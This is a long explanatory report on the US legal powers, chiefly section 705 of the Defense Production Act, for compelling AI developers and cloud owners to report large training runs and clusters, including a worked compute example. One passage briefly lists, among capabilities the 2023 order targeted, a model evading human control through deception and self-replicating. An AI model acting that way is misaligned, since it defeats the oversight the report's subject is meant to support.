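# Legal authorities for compelling compute and training-run reporting in the United States

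## What would be reported, and where the power to require it comes from

AI developers have no general duty to tell the federal government when they train a very large model in the United States, and Congress has never enacted one. Since 2023, officials who wanted such reports have relied on older statutes written for war production, foreign emergencies and exports. Most of the legal argument is about how much reporting those statutes allow the government to require.

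### Training runs, clusters and weights

A current AI model is a huge set of numbers arranged in a fixed pattern. Researchers call these numbers parameters, while policy writers mostly call them model weights. A training run is the computing job that sets the weights. The computer works through an enormous quantity of text, images or other examples and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model's outputs fit the examples well. Anyone who has the finished weights and enough chips can run the model, and copying the weights costs almost nothing, so officials who ask about the size of a run usually also ask how the developer protects the weights.

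Engineers give the size of a run in operations. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and the total over the whole run is the training compute. It is easy to mix this up with the speed of the hardware, which is a number of operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion operations per second: in a week it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 of them. The 2023 executive order on AI set its reporting threshold for training runs at 10^26. At the A100's rated speed, 10,000 of those chips would need about a year to get there. (Developers now use much faster chips, and no chip keeps up its rated speed for a whole run.)

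Training at this scale takes thousands of chips working together. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses "cluster" for any amount of compute that functions as a single system, even across several locations. The 2023 order used a narrower definition, machines networked within one data center, which leaves a gap in cluster reporting if a developer links several sites. A cluster threshold measures capacity in operations per second, while a training-run threshold measures the total operations in one job, so a company can meet one threshold without meeting the other. For example, it might own a large cluster and use it only to run existing models for customers. Heim and Koessler note that a duty to report clusters applies to anyone who possesses the machines, whatever they use them for.

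### Why governments count compute

A reporting threshold is the amount of training compute or cluster capacity above which a duty to report applies. The concern is what the finished model can do, and a government would ideally base its threshold on that, but nobody can test a model's abilities before the model exists. Heim and Koessler's main argument for using compute is that a developer can easily estimate it from the plan for the run before the run starts. A cloud provider can also confirm the figure without seeing the developer's trade secrets. And because compute is expensive, a high threshold exempts small companies.

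The link between compute and risk is statistical. Researchers have found that models trained with more compute make smaller errors in predicting their data, a pattern described by scaling laws, and smaller errors tend to go with broader abilities. Sastry and colleagues add that data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and hard to see, while a large training run needs thousands of specialized chips and a lot of electricity. They also note that a handful of firms dominate the supply chain for those chips.

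Compute remains a crude proxy for danger, as Heim and Koessler acknowledge, because some models above a threshold pose little danger and some small specialized models pose a lot. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute every year, which is a reason to lower a threshold over time. Better evidence that models of a given size are harmless, or a growing number of modest-sized companies above the threshold, would be a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that pace, the largest runs go from 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, to 10^26 in under two years. The researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that such thresholds may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should use a threshold only as a first filter for deciding which models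 to examine, and that evidence about the particular model should determine what safeguards its developer needs.

Which compute to count is also in dispute. After the main run, called pre-training, developers refine a model with further jobs. Heim and Koessler would leave these out of the total, partly because the extra compute was usually about 1% of pre-training, and 14% in the largest case they knew of, setting aside one small robotics model. But they also cite estimates that such refinement can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, and the drafters of the EU act chose to count it. Developers have since put far more compute into this later stage, so an exclusion that left out little in 2024 could now leave out a substantial part of the work.

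### Four duties that people often confuse

A reporting duty requires a company to send information to the government when a threshold, a date or an event triggers it. California already has an event-based version. Developers there have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and a panel that advises Governor Gavin Newsom wants to cut that to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). A developer would file a training-run report because the run is large, even if nothing has gone wrong, and preferably before the run begins. Both kinds of report can use the same form and go to the same agency, but a law that requires only incident reports would leave officials unaware of a very large run that went smoothly. The California panel also proposed an intermediate requirement, that developers disclose how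 much compute they use to automate AI development.

A record-keeping rule requires a company to create and keep documents that officials see only if they ask. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer 2026) describes guidance that three federal agencies published in October 2026 on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The guidance covers tamper-resistant logs, the reconstruction of what an agent did, after-action reports, and a channel for sharing incidents and near-misses with the agencies. It is voluntary. If Congress made it compulsory, most of it would be record-keeping, and only the use of the channel would be reporting.

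Under a customer identification requirement, a cloud provider would have to establish who is renting its machines, much as a bank must check who is opening an account. This information alone would not show what the customer trains.

Licensing is by far the most restrictive of the four, because the company must get permission first and the government can refuse. Exports of advanced chips work this way, and a sale without a required licence is unlawful. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that, according to licensing records, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. Under a reporting duty, by contrast, a developer that files its report can go ahead with the run even if officials object. Sastry and colleagues also separate the two, listing compulsory reports from developers and cloud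 providers as tools for visibility and measures that block a run as tools for enforcement.

A statute that lets an agency collect information does not by itself let the agency withhold permission, and a statute on export licences may not apply to a company that exports nothing.

### How a federal demand becomes binding

A federal duty on a private company starts with a statute in which Congress grants a power. Many older statutes grant it to the President, who then delegates it, usually by executive order, to a department with the staff to use it. If Congress names the agency itself, no delegation is needed. The agency can make a rule for a whole class of companies, issue an order to one of them, or send a subpoena, a formal demand for documents or testimony. Congress must also have authorized a penalty for violating the rule, order or subpoena. If any of this is missing, a company may still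 choose to cooperate, but the government cannot compel it to.

Making a rule takes time because an agency ordinarily publishes a draft, takes comments and then issues a final version. The draft is not binding. Agencies can sometimes move faster with an interim rule, which usually takes effect before they have addressed the comments. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule on November 16, 2026, about Chinese developers who rent computing power on restricted chips in overseas data centers.

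In autumn 2026, several official statements lacked part of the legal machinery needed to create a binding requirement. President Trump announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates public companies, would make the term "super intelligence" mandatory in place of "AI". According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), the commission would probably need to go through rulemaking to make the term binding, which would include a cost-benefit analysis and could be followed by a free-speech lawsuit. Trump had already signed an executive order on the same subject. The order binds federal agencies, but Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that it places no obligation on private parties, carries no penalty and cannot change the definition of artificial intelligence in any statute, which only Congress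 can do.

A case closer to training runs came from the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force that Trump announced in October, which declared that developers "must immediately disclose" incidents involving their models. The wording is that of a legal duty, but Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg, notes that the task force did not specify the consequences of failing to disclose. By mid-November its officials were urging agencies to limit companies' legal liability for 12 months so that developers would be more willing to report incidents, which suggests that the government depended on their cooperation.

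### The steel seizure case

A President cannot supply the missing statute himself. The main authority for this rule is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike for April 9, 1952. President Truman believed that a stoppage would endanger the supply of weapons, so a few hours before the strike was due to begin, he issued an executive order directing the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. On June 2, the Supreme Court ruled against the government, six to three.

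Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the President's power to issue the order "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself". He found that no statute authorized the seizure. Two statutes, including the Defense Production Act of 1950, allowed the government to take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them and called the act's seizure procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". In 1947 Congress had also considered seizure as a remedy for strikes and rejected it. Black held that the Constitution did not authorize the seizure either. The President's powers as commander in chief did not extend to taking private property to settle a labor dispute, and his duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed did not allow him to make laws. Black concluded that Truman had done a legislature's work by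 setting a policy and prescribing rules of conduct to carry it out.

Later lawyers have relied on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in *Youngstown v. Sawyer* (1952) at least as much as on the majority opinion. Jackson sorted presidential acts by Congress's position on them. The President's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the act, uncertain when Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, and "at its lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress.

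If a President ordered AI developers to report their training runs and cited only his general constitutional powers, he would be making a rule for private companies, as Truman did on a larger scale when he seized the steel mills. Government lawyers would answer that reporting burdens a company far less than losing its mills. They would add that Congress has never rejected training-run reporting as it rejected seizure, so the order falls into Justice Jackson's uncertain middle category. The second argument has some force, but the first does little to answer Justice Black's opinion, which depends on who may make such a rule and hardly at all on how burdensome the rule is. The case would be weak, and the Biden administration did not try to make it. Its 2023 order based the reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, and *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production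 Act* (Boak, 2024) reported the following January that companies would begin to file under that law. Such an order gets its binding force from the statute, so the dispute is over what the statute allows.

### The three statutes

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950, in the first months of the Korean War, to let the President direct and support private industry for the national defense. The Act's seizure power lapsed in 1953, but section 705, which lets the President obtain information and reports from any person, remains in force.

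Congress passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) in 1977 to limit the economic powers that Presidents had been using in declared emergencies. Once the President has declared an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad, the Act lets him regulate or block dealings in which a foreign country or national has an interest.

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018 gave a permanent legal basis to controls on exports of civilian and dual-use (both civilian and military) goods and technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs those controls, mostly by requiring licences.

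### The position in December 2026

At the start of December 2026, no general federal duty to report training runs is in force. Lawyers at Cravath, Swaine & Moore, interviewed for Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), state that the United States has no single comprehensive federal law on AI. That alone would not rule out a narrow reporting rule, but the executive branch has added only voluntary measures this year. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes both the June order on government scrutiny of advanced models before release and the accord that six technology companies signed in September.

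In Congress, reporting requirements are still only bills. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced one on incident reports in June, complaining in his announcement that the United States had no clear and formal mechanism to learn when something goes wrong with AI (Gladewater Mirror, *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*). The broader FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish information, report safety incidents and submit to outside review (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Lau and colleagues found that one of the act's two authors was still rewriting it on December 1. On the same day, Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* listed mandatory incident reporting among the things the next Congress might pass.

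Although there is no general duty to report, an agency with power under one of the older statutes can still demand information from a single developer by questionnaire or subpoena, and the public might not hear of it.

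## Section 705 and its use for AI reports in 2023 and 2024

A demand of that kind would most likely come from BIS, under section 705 of the DPA. Congress passed the section in 1950 and has amended it several times since. It appears in the U.S. Code under the title *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden used it as the legal basis for compulsory reports on AI training. President Trump revoked the order just under fifteen months later.

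### Who must answer, and for what purpose

The President may demand information from "any person". *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (U.S. Congress, 1950) defines "person" to include individuals, corporations, partnerships, any other organized group, and state and local governments. A company of any size can receive a demand, even if it holds no defense contract. President Obama delegated the power to the Secretary of Commerce in 2012, and the Commerce Department then delegated it to BIS.

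BIS reads "any person" very broadly. It explained in its survey procedures in the Federal Register (2015) that it can survey a company with even a remote connection to the industry under study, such as a raw-materials supplier several transactions away from the finished product. It also surveys universities, non-profit organizations and government agencies. On that reading, BIS could send questions about AI training to chip distributors and data center owners as well as developers.

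Section 705 lets the President require reports, require people to keep records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The words "or otherwise" are important for AI because they let an agency send a questionnaire to a few companies without first making a rule about AI. Recipients have some procedural protections. A company can keep its original records at its own offices if it supplies copies certified under oath, and anyone who receives a subpoena may bring a lawyer.

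Section 705 covers only information "necessary or appropriate" to the enforcement or administration of the DPA itself. It supports the rest of the act and is not a general power to collect information about American industry. The main surviving parts of the act let the President put defense orders ahead of a company's other orders, allocate materials, services and facilities, and help companies expand production, for example with loan guarantees. If he wanted a cloud provider to serve the Defense Department before its other customers, he could first use section 705 to ask how much capacity the provider has. Congress left him to judge what is necessary or appropriate, which gives him a good deal of room, but the information must still be connected to the act.

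In 2003 Congress added a sentence to section 705 confirming that the President may use the section to study how well American industry can meet defense needs. BIS relies on this sentence for its industrial-base surveys. A study does not have to lead to a priority order or a loan, and BIS usually produces findings and policy recommendations. The act defines the "domestic industrial base" as domestic sources that provide, or could reasonably be expected to provide, materials or services for national defense needs in peacetime, emergency or war. The main legal question about what BIS did next is whether the safety tests of an AI model belong in a study of that base.

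### National defense and critical infrastructure

Congress gave "national defense" a broad definition in the act. It covers producing and building things for the armed forces or the energy supply, stockpiling, space programs, homeland security, and aid to other countries' militaries or critical infrastructure, along with any directly related activity. The definition also includes certain emergency preparedness work and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". It therefore includes much that most people would not call defense, such as repairing a power grid after a storm.

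The act treats a physical or computer-based system as critical infrastructure if the country depends on it so heavily that damaging or destroying it would cripple national security, a term that here includes the economy and public health or safety. All four parts of the definition of homeland security concern terrorism: preventing attacks, reducing vulnerability to them, limiting the damage and recovering from it. Homeland security would therefore cover a terrorist group's use of an AI model to design a pathogen but not an accident with the same model, which the government would have to bring in through critical infrastructure or one of the other terms.

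### Conditions, enforcement and penalties

Congress required the President to issue regulations before using section 705. The regulations must allow an inquiry only after someone with the authority to do so has defined its scope and purpose, and it is assured that no federal or other responsible agency can already supply adequate and authoritative data.

BIS wrote these conditions into Part 702 of its regulations in 2015, and the text appears on its website in *Industrial Base Surveys*. Its version of the second condition is a little looser than the statute's. BIS asks whether the data are already available to BIS, and it explained in the 2015 Federal Register notice that it may request information that another agency holds but BIS cannot get. So if the Defense Department had a developer's figures and would not share them, BIS could make the developer supply them again.

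BIS surveys must also comply with the Paperwork Reduction Act. The White House budget office reviews each survey before BIS sends it, and nobody can be penalized for ignoring a federal questionnaire that lacks a valid control number from that office. BIS has a standing clearance for its industry surveys, so it can start a new one much more quickly.

BIS can also excuse a recipient from answering, for example because it has no physical presence in the United States, has no connection with the technology under study, or has been in business for less than a year. Exempting new companies probably does little harm in a survey of bearing manufacturers, but an AI start-up with enough money could rent a large computing cluster and train a very large model within its first year. BIS does not have to grant an exemption, and a company that requests one should still prepare its answers because the request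 does not suspend the deadline.

If a recipient does not respond, BIS can issue a subpoena. If the recipient ignores the subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the court can punish disobedience as contempt. Section 706 also lets the President seek an injunction. Willful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Congress last changed the maximum fine in 1992, when it raised it from $1,000. That amount is trivial for a company that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations. Contempt, and prison for individuals, are stronger threats, but a company willing to fight could spend months in court, and a training run may be over by then.

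Companies are not liable for complying with a DPA rule or order, even if a court later finds it invalid. BIS takes the position that the duty to respond overrides private non-disclosure agreements, so a cloud provider could not refuse to answer on the ground that it had promised a customer secrecy. Section 705's confidentiality clause restricts what the government may publish.

### What the 2023 order required

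Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose two reporting duties in accordance with the DPA. The stated aim was to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for the national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure. The order took its definition of critical infrastructure from the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 instead of the DPA, although an order that depends on the DPA can reach only as far as the DPA's definitions.

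The duty on developers applied to companies that were developing a "potential dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. Biden defined a dual-use foundation model as one that

- developers train on broad data, generally with self-supervision (learning from the data itself, without human labels);
- contains at least tens of billions of parameters;
- works across a wide range of contexts; and
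- performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety.

His examples of the last item were helping non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards for users.

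These companies had to report to the government on three subjects on an ongoing basis. The first was current and planned training, including how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. The second was who owned and possessed the model weights and how the companies guarded them. The third was the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail or do harm, and what the companies had done to make the model safer. The tests were to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Until that guidance existed, the companies had to report any tests they had carried out on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and the model's possible self-replication.

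Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster had a separate and much shorter list of things to report: its existence, location and computing power. This duty applied to individuals as well as companies.

In section 4.2(b), Biden told the Secretary to define the technical conditions that would trigger these duties and to keep them up to date. He also set interim thresholds:

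- for a model, more than 10^26 operations in training;
- for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, more than 10^23 operations;
- for a cluster, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, with all the machines in a single data center and network links of over 100 gigabits per second between them.

The machines did not all have to connect directly. If machine A had a fast link to B, and B to C, all three counted as part of the same cluster. A cluster at the threshold would take under 12 days to perform 10^26 operations at its theoretical maximum speed, and several weeks in practice.

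The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one, presumably because a small model trained mostly on genetic data might still help someone design a pathogen. But a model trained only on protein sequences has not learned from broad data and may have far fewer than tens of billions of parameters, so its developer could have argued that it fell outside the definition and that the reporting duty did not apply. The general threshold had a smaller flaw, because it described a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, although the government wanted reports on runs still being planned.

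The order set no penalties of its own, so only the penalties in section 705 backed these duties. Biden used IEEPA instead for cloud providers with foreign customers, in a later paragraph of the same section of the order.

### The survey of January 2024

BIS issued a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline. The fullest official account of the survey is a short passage in the Federal Register (2024), where BIS said it had surveyed companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. It did not name the companies there, and under its regulations it treats every answer as confidential.

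A survey was the fastest way to comply with the order because part 702 already existed, the budget office had already cleared BIS's surveys as a group, and section 705 did not require a new rule. But a survey collects answers as of one date, while Biden had asked for information on an ongoing basis. It also goes only to the companies that officials choose, so a developer that BIS had never heard of would not have received one. To monitor training runs, BIS therefore needed a rule that required companies to come forward themselves.

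### The proposed rule of September 2024

BIS published the proposed rule on September 11, 2024, and took comments until October 11. It would have added section 702.7 to the survey regulations.

Much of the notice explains why the information was a defense matter. BIS said that manufacturers already use AI in aircraft, tanks, missile launchers, satellites and radar, and that defense contractors would need the most capable models to remain competitive. It argued that the government therefore had to know how many companies were building such models, and what the models were like, to decide whether to stimulate their development. It also said that unreliable models could cause accidents in military equipment, that hostile actors might disable or manipulate models the government had come to rely on, and that the defense industry had to prepare for adversaries who used models to make weapons. BIS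 quoted only the first sentence of the DPA's definition of national defense and omitted the one on critical infrastructure protection, which Biden had invoked in the order. It evidently preferred to justify the rule by the needs of the armed forces and their suppliers.

The proposal changed several of the order's terms:

| | Executive order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
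| Training run | More than 10^26 operations | Unchanged |
| Biological-sequence model | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20, "without sparsity" |
| Cluster network | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster location | A single data center | No such condition |
| Timing | "On an ongoing basis" | Every quarter, with plans for the next six months |

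The proposed rule's higher network speed would have exempted owners of clusters with slower links, such as 200 gigabits per second, but dropping the single-site condition could have brought in some owners who had been exempt. For example, a company with two buildings, each containing machines capable of 6 × 10^19 operations per second, would not reach the order's threshold in either building. Under the proposed rule, if the company joined the buildings with data center networking of more than 300 gigabits per second, it would own one cluster capable of 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second and would have to report it. Some chips can skip calculations that involve zeros, and manufacturers quote higher speeds for that mode, so BIS used the phrase "without sparsity" to specify the ordinary speed.

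BIS also tried to settle how developers should count operations. Training a model consists largely of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third, which engineers sometimes count as one operation but the proposed rule counted as two. Under the rule, "training" included any process by which a model learns from data, including the refinement after pre-training that Heim and Koessler would leave out of the total. But BIS did not say whether a developer should add up separate jobs on the same model, so a company that did 0.7 × 10^26 operations of pre-training and then 0.5 × 10^26 of refinement might have reported either one run above the threshold or none.

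The trigger no longer depended on dangerous abilities, so any AI training run above 10^26 operations would have required a notification, even one for a weather-forecasting model. BIS's follow-up questions would still have focused on dual-use foundation models, so the developer of a weather model might have had little to report.

The duty would have covered U.S. citizens and permanent residents, entities organized under U.S. law, including their foreign branches, and any individual in the United States. They would have had to email BIS by April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15, listing any activity above the thresholds in the quarter just ended and any planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, to be answered within 30 calendar days. Respondents would have had 14 days to correct an incomplete response and seven days to clarify an answer. After its last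 notification, a company would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report.

The questions would have covered the order's three subjects, plus other information about the models' safety and reliability or about activities or risks that concern national security. The notice lists this fourth subject among those that section 4.2(a)(i) of the order "mandates", but the order contains only three. BIS therefore proposed to collect more than Biden had told it to, and this open-ended category would have been the hardest to connect with the DPA.

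BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". The range is wide given that BIS had surveyed the developers seven months earlier, though an exact figure might have revealed something about their answers. BIS estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents. With 15 respondents, that would average about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time.

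BIS asked in particular for comments on how often companies should report, how the government should collect and store information that it described as "extremely sensitive", and where it should set the thresholds. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Hodan Omaar (2024) of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, objected to using computing thresholds to decide which companies must report. The proposed rule was more open to this objection than the order, because it had dropped the capability test from the trigger. The best defense of the threshold is that it decided only who had to send a short email, after which BIS could ask about the model itself. BIS never issued a final rule, so it never published a reply.

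### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a model on 40,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second. The run lasts 90 days, and the chips average 40% of their peak because they spend much of the time waiting for data or for one another.

- Peak speed of the cluster: 40,000 × 10^15 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second
- Average speed during the run: 4 × 10^19 × 0.4 = 1.6 × 10^19 operations per second
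- Length of the run: 90 × 86,400 = 7.776 million seconds
- Total: 1.6 × 10^19 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 1.24 × 10^26 operations

The developer must report the run because it exceeds 10^26. It does not have to report the cluster, whose peak is only 40% of the 10^20 threshold. Reaching that threshold would take 100,000 of these chips. Someone who owned 120,000 of them and never trained a model would have to report only the cluster.

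The run's total falls below the 10^26 threshold if the chips average less than about 32% of peak, so a developer who expected 30% could in good faith have planned a run of 9.3 × 10^25 operations and reported nothing in advance. The counting convention has a larger effect. If the developer's engineers counted each multiplication and addition together as one operation, their total would be 6.2 × 10^25.

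The quarterly timetable also affects how much warning the government gets. If the run starts on May 1 and the developer has planned it by April 15, BIS hears about it two weeks beforehand. If the developer decides on April 20, its first notification is not due until July 15. By then the run is 75 days old, having passed 10^26 operations on about day 73. BIS would have to send its questions after the notification, and the developer would have 30 days to answer, so it could wait until mid-August to give any details, after the run ends on July 30.

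### The January 2025 revocation

On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order with Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In another order, reproduced in the notes to the U.S. Code, he told his advisers on science, AI and national security to review everything agencies had done under Biden's.

The proposed rule never became binding, and a July 2026 copy of the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, shows that Part 702 still ends at section 702.6. In 2015, BIS had taken 134 days to turn its proposed survey procedures into a final rule, although it received only two comments and made no substantive changes. The AI proposal was far more contentious, and BIS had only 131 days between its publication and the revocation. If BIS had finished in time, the new administration would ordinarily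 have needed another round of rulemaking to repeal the requirement. Because BIS did not finish, the revocation alone ended the instruction to collect reports on an ongoing basis.

The revocation did not affect section 705, the 2012 delegation or the survey procedures in Part 702, since none of them depended on Biden's order. BIS could send AI developers another questionnaire without a new executive order if the scope and purpose fit the DPA and the Office of Management and Budget approved. To require every developer above a threshold to report without being asked, BIS would have to start a new rulemaking.

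## Whether section 705 can lawfully reach AI training runs

A new rulemaking would reopen a legal dispute that nobody had settled when Trump revoked Biden's order. To defend compulsory reports on AI training under section 705, officials have to make good four claims:

- AI developers belong to the industry that supports the national defense.
- The information helps the government administer the DPA or study that industry, although no production order or subsidy depends on it.
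- Congress authorized standing reports as well as one-time surveys.
- The results of safety tests, and the measures that protect a model, count as information about what industry can do.

The 2024 proposal needed all of these. A single survey of computing capacity would need much less, so the answer depends heavily on what BIS asks for.

Mehra (2025), a Yale law student, makes the fullest published case against the 2023 order in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University. Mehra argues that Congress wrote the DPA to secure supplies for defense and that Biden stretched it to regulate a technology. On the other side, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* (2024), from the legal research group LawAI, lists the DPA among the most promising existing laws for overseeing advanced AI, but adds that a robust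 system would almost certainly need new legislation. *The White House Chapter*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, also counts the act among the powers a President could use on AI. Courts judge a rule on the reasons the agency gave for it, so the most important defense is the one BIS published in the Federal Register with its proposed rule.

### AI developers as part of the defense industry

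BIS's examples of AI already in military use were specialized systems. It cited companies including Shield AI, which had flown aircraft with AI pilots, and Northrop Grumman, which uses AI to help troops who have lost GPS. BIS wrote only that dual-use foundation models "could" improve such products. So in 2024, the claim that the developers of these models supported the national defense was partly a prediction.

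A forecast that a laboratory will meet defense needs may be enough, because the act's domestic industrial base includes sources that are only "reasonably expected" to meet them. A critic could respond that Congress defined a "domestic source" as a business that does work in the United States or Canada under a government contract for a critical component or critical technology item. Read literally, that definition excludes a laboratory without such a contract. But this reading makes the words "reasonably expected" almost redundant. It also depends on a term that does not appear in section 705, which refers to "the United States industrial base", a phrase the act does not define.

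A President could easily strengthen the case for applying section 705 to AI training runs by designating the most capable AI models as essential to the national defense. The act's definition of critical technology includes any technology the President designates this way. BIS did not rely on such a designation in 2024.

Mehra objects that Congress confined "national defense" to tangible matters such as military operations, energy and critical infrastructure, and that AI is not in short supply, citing AI market revenues of more than $214 billion in the year after Biden's order. Ample supply would count against a subsidy, because the President must find a shortfall in the domestic industrial base before he can buy or subsidize goods under section 303 of the act, according to the Congressional Research Service. Section 705 has no such condition, and one would make little sense there, since officials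 often have to question an industry to find out whether there is a shortage.

She also accepts that the act properly covers some AI work, including funding autonomous weapons and AI tools for battlefield decisions. The government could hardly fund those without AI developers. The claim has since become easier to defend. By February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a Pentagon contract, and other leading developers had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

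### Information that no order or subsidy depends on

Mehra's best textual argument rests on section 705's limit to "the enforcement or the administration of this Act". She accepts that the President has wide discretion within that limit, but argues that the 2023 reports would mostly have helped officials design future AI regulation, which is not one of the act's purposes.

Some of her evidence for this is weak. The passages she quotes about fraud, discrimination, displaced workers and labels for AI-generated content come from the order's general statements of purpose and policy. Section 4.2, which imposed the reporting duties, had the narrower aim of keeping safe and reliable AI available.

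BIS responded to this objection by saying that the reports would help it decide whether to stimulate the development of these models. That might mean a loan guarantee or a purchase commitment under Title III, the part of the act that helps companies expand production. The Congressional Research Service similarly says that a President may need a detailed understanding of industry that only private companies can supply to use the act's powers well, especially those in Title III. On this view, administering the act includes deciding whether to use it, so a survey is lawful even if it leads to a decision to do nothing.

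Section 705 must allow the government to gather some information before it acts, but the limit of that power is unclear. BIS did not identify any shortage it suspected or any order it was considering. Nearly every industry sells something the armed forces use, so under reasoning this loose BIS could demand quarterly reports from almost any business, including bakeries.

Mehra would set the limit with *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which the federal appeals court in Washington reviewed an order President Clinton issued under the Procurement Act. She reads the case as requiring a clear connection, or "nexus", between a presidential order and the purposes of the statute behind it, so that a merely possible benefit to the government is not enough. But the court set the order aside because it conflicted with federal labor law, which weakens the case's support for her test. Still, some test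 of this kind seems unavoidable, and BIS's reasoning would probably meet a lenient version of it.

She adds two further requirements that do not appear in section 705, a specific and identifiable threat and a tangible defense need. She draws them from the history of the act, which runs from minerals in the Korean War through the Trans-Alaska pipeline to ventilators in the COVID-19 pandemic. Most of that history concerns orders and subsidies under Titles I and III, so it offers little evidence about the limits of a power to collect information. Some of it also conflicts with her requirements. Trump used the act to keep meat-processing plants open and Biden used it for baby formula, and she has to count both as mistakes.

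BIS has a simpler route under the sentence about industry studies, because a study needs no order or subsidy behind it. Mehra quotes the sentence but applies the "enforcement or administration" limit without explaining why it should govern studies too. She could argue that because the President's authority "includes" such studies, they are part of a limited power and subject to the same limit. The better reading seems to be that Congress, by including them, settled that a study of industry's ability to support the national defense falls within the limit. BIS would still have to show that its questions are about that ability, which is easier for some questions than for others.

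### Quarterly reports

Section 705 does not limit the government to a single round of questions. Congress let the President act "by regulation", and a regulation normally applies until an agency repeals it. He can also require people to keep records, which is a continuing duty. In the act's opening statement of policy, Congress wrote that departments responsible for defense acquisition "should continuously assess" the industrial base. BIS similarly said that it needed "an ongoing assessment of the AI industry". The policy statement grants no power, and BIS does not handle defense acquisition, but the statement does show that Congress thought of assessment as ongoing.

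The objection to quarterly reports rests mostly on how the government has used section 705. An article in Lawfare, a national security law publication, argues that governing advanced AI through Title VII, which contains section 705, runs counter to the title's intended marginal role. The Congressional Research Service notes that section 705 has many potential uses but is mainly associated with industrial-base assessments, which monitor trends, benchmark performance and raise awareness of shrinking manufacturing capacity. Such an assessment ends in a report. The 2024 proposal had no end date and would have covered every company that crossed a threshold, so it looked more like supervision of an activity than a study of an industry.

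Section 705 gives this objection some support, because BIS must define an inquiry's scope and purpose in advance, which is harder when the inquiry has no end. BIS would reply that AI changes too fast for occasional surveys. A count of large training runs from January could be badly wrong by December, while a count of ball-bearing factories probably would not be. BIS also kept the repetition modest, because companies that had answered the January 2024 survey would have reported only later changes.

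Comments on the 2024 proposed rule divided along similar lines. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, acknowledged BIS's role under the order and the DPA but objected to the operational burden of quarterly reporting. Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a conservative advocacy group, called the rule an abuse of the act and asked BIS to withdraw it. A court that agreed with SIIA might send the timetable back to BIS for a better explanation, or prefer reports twice a year, without deciding that section 705 excludes periodic reports. The objection to the frequency of reporting has less support in the statute than any other objection to the proposal.

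### Safety tests and security measures

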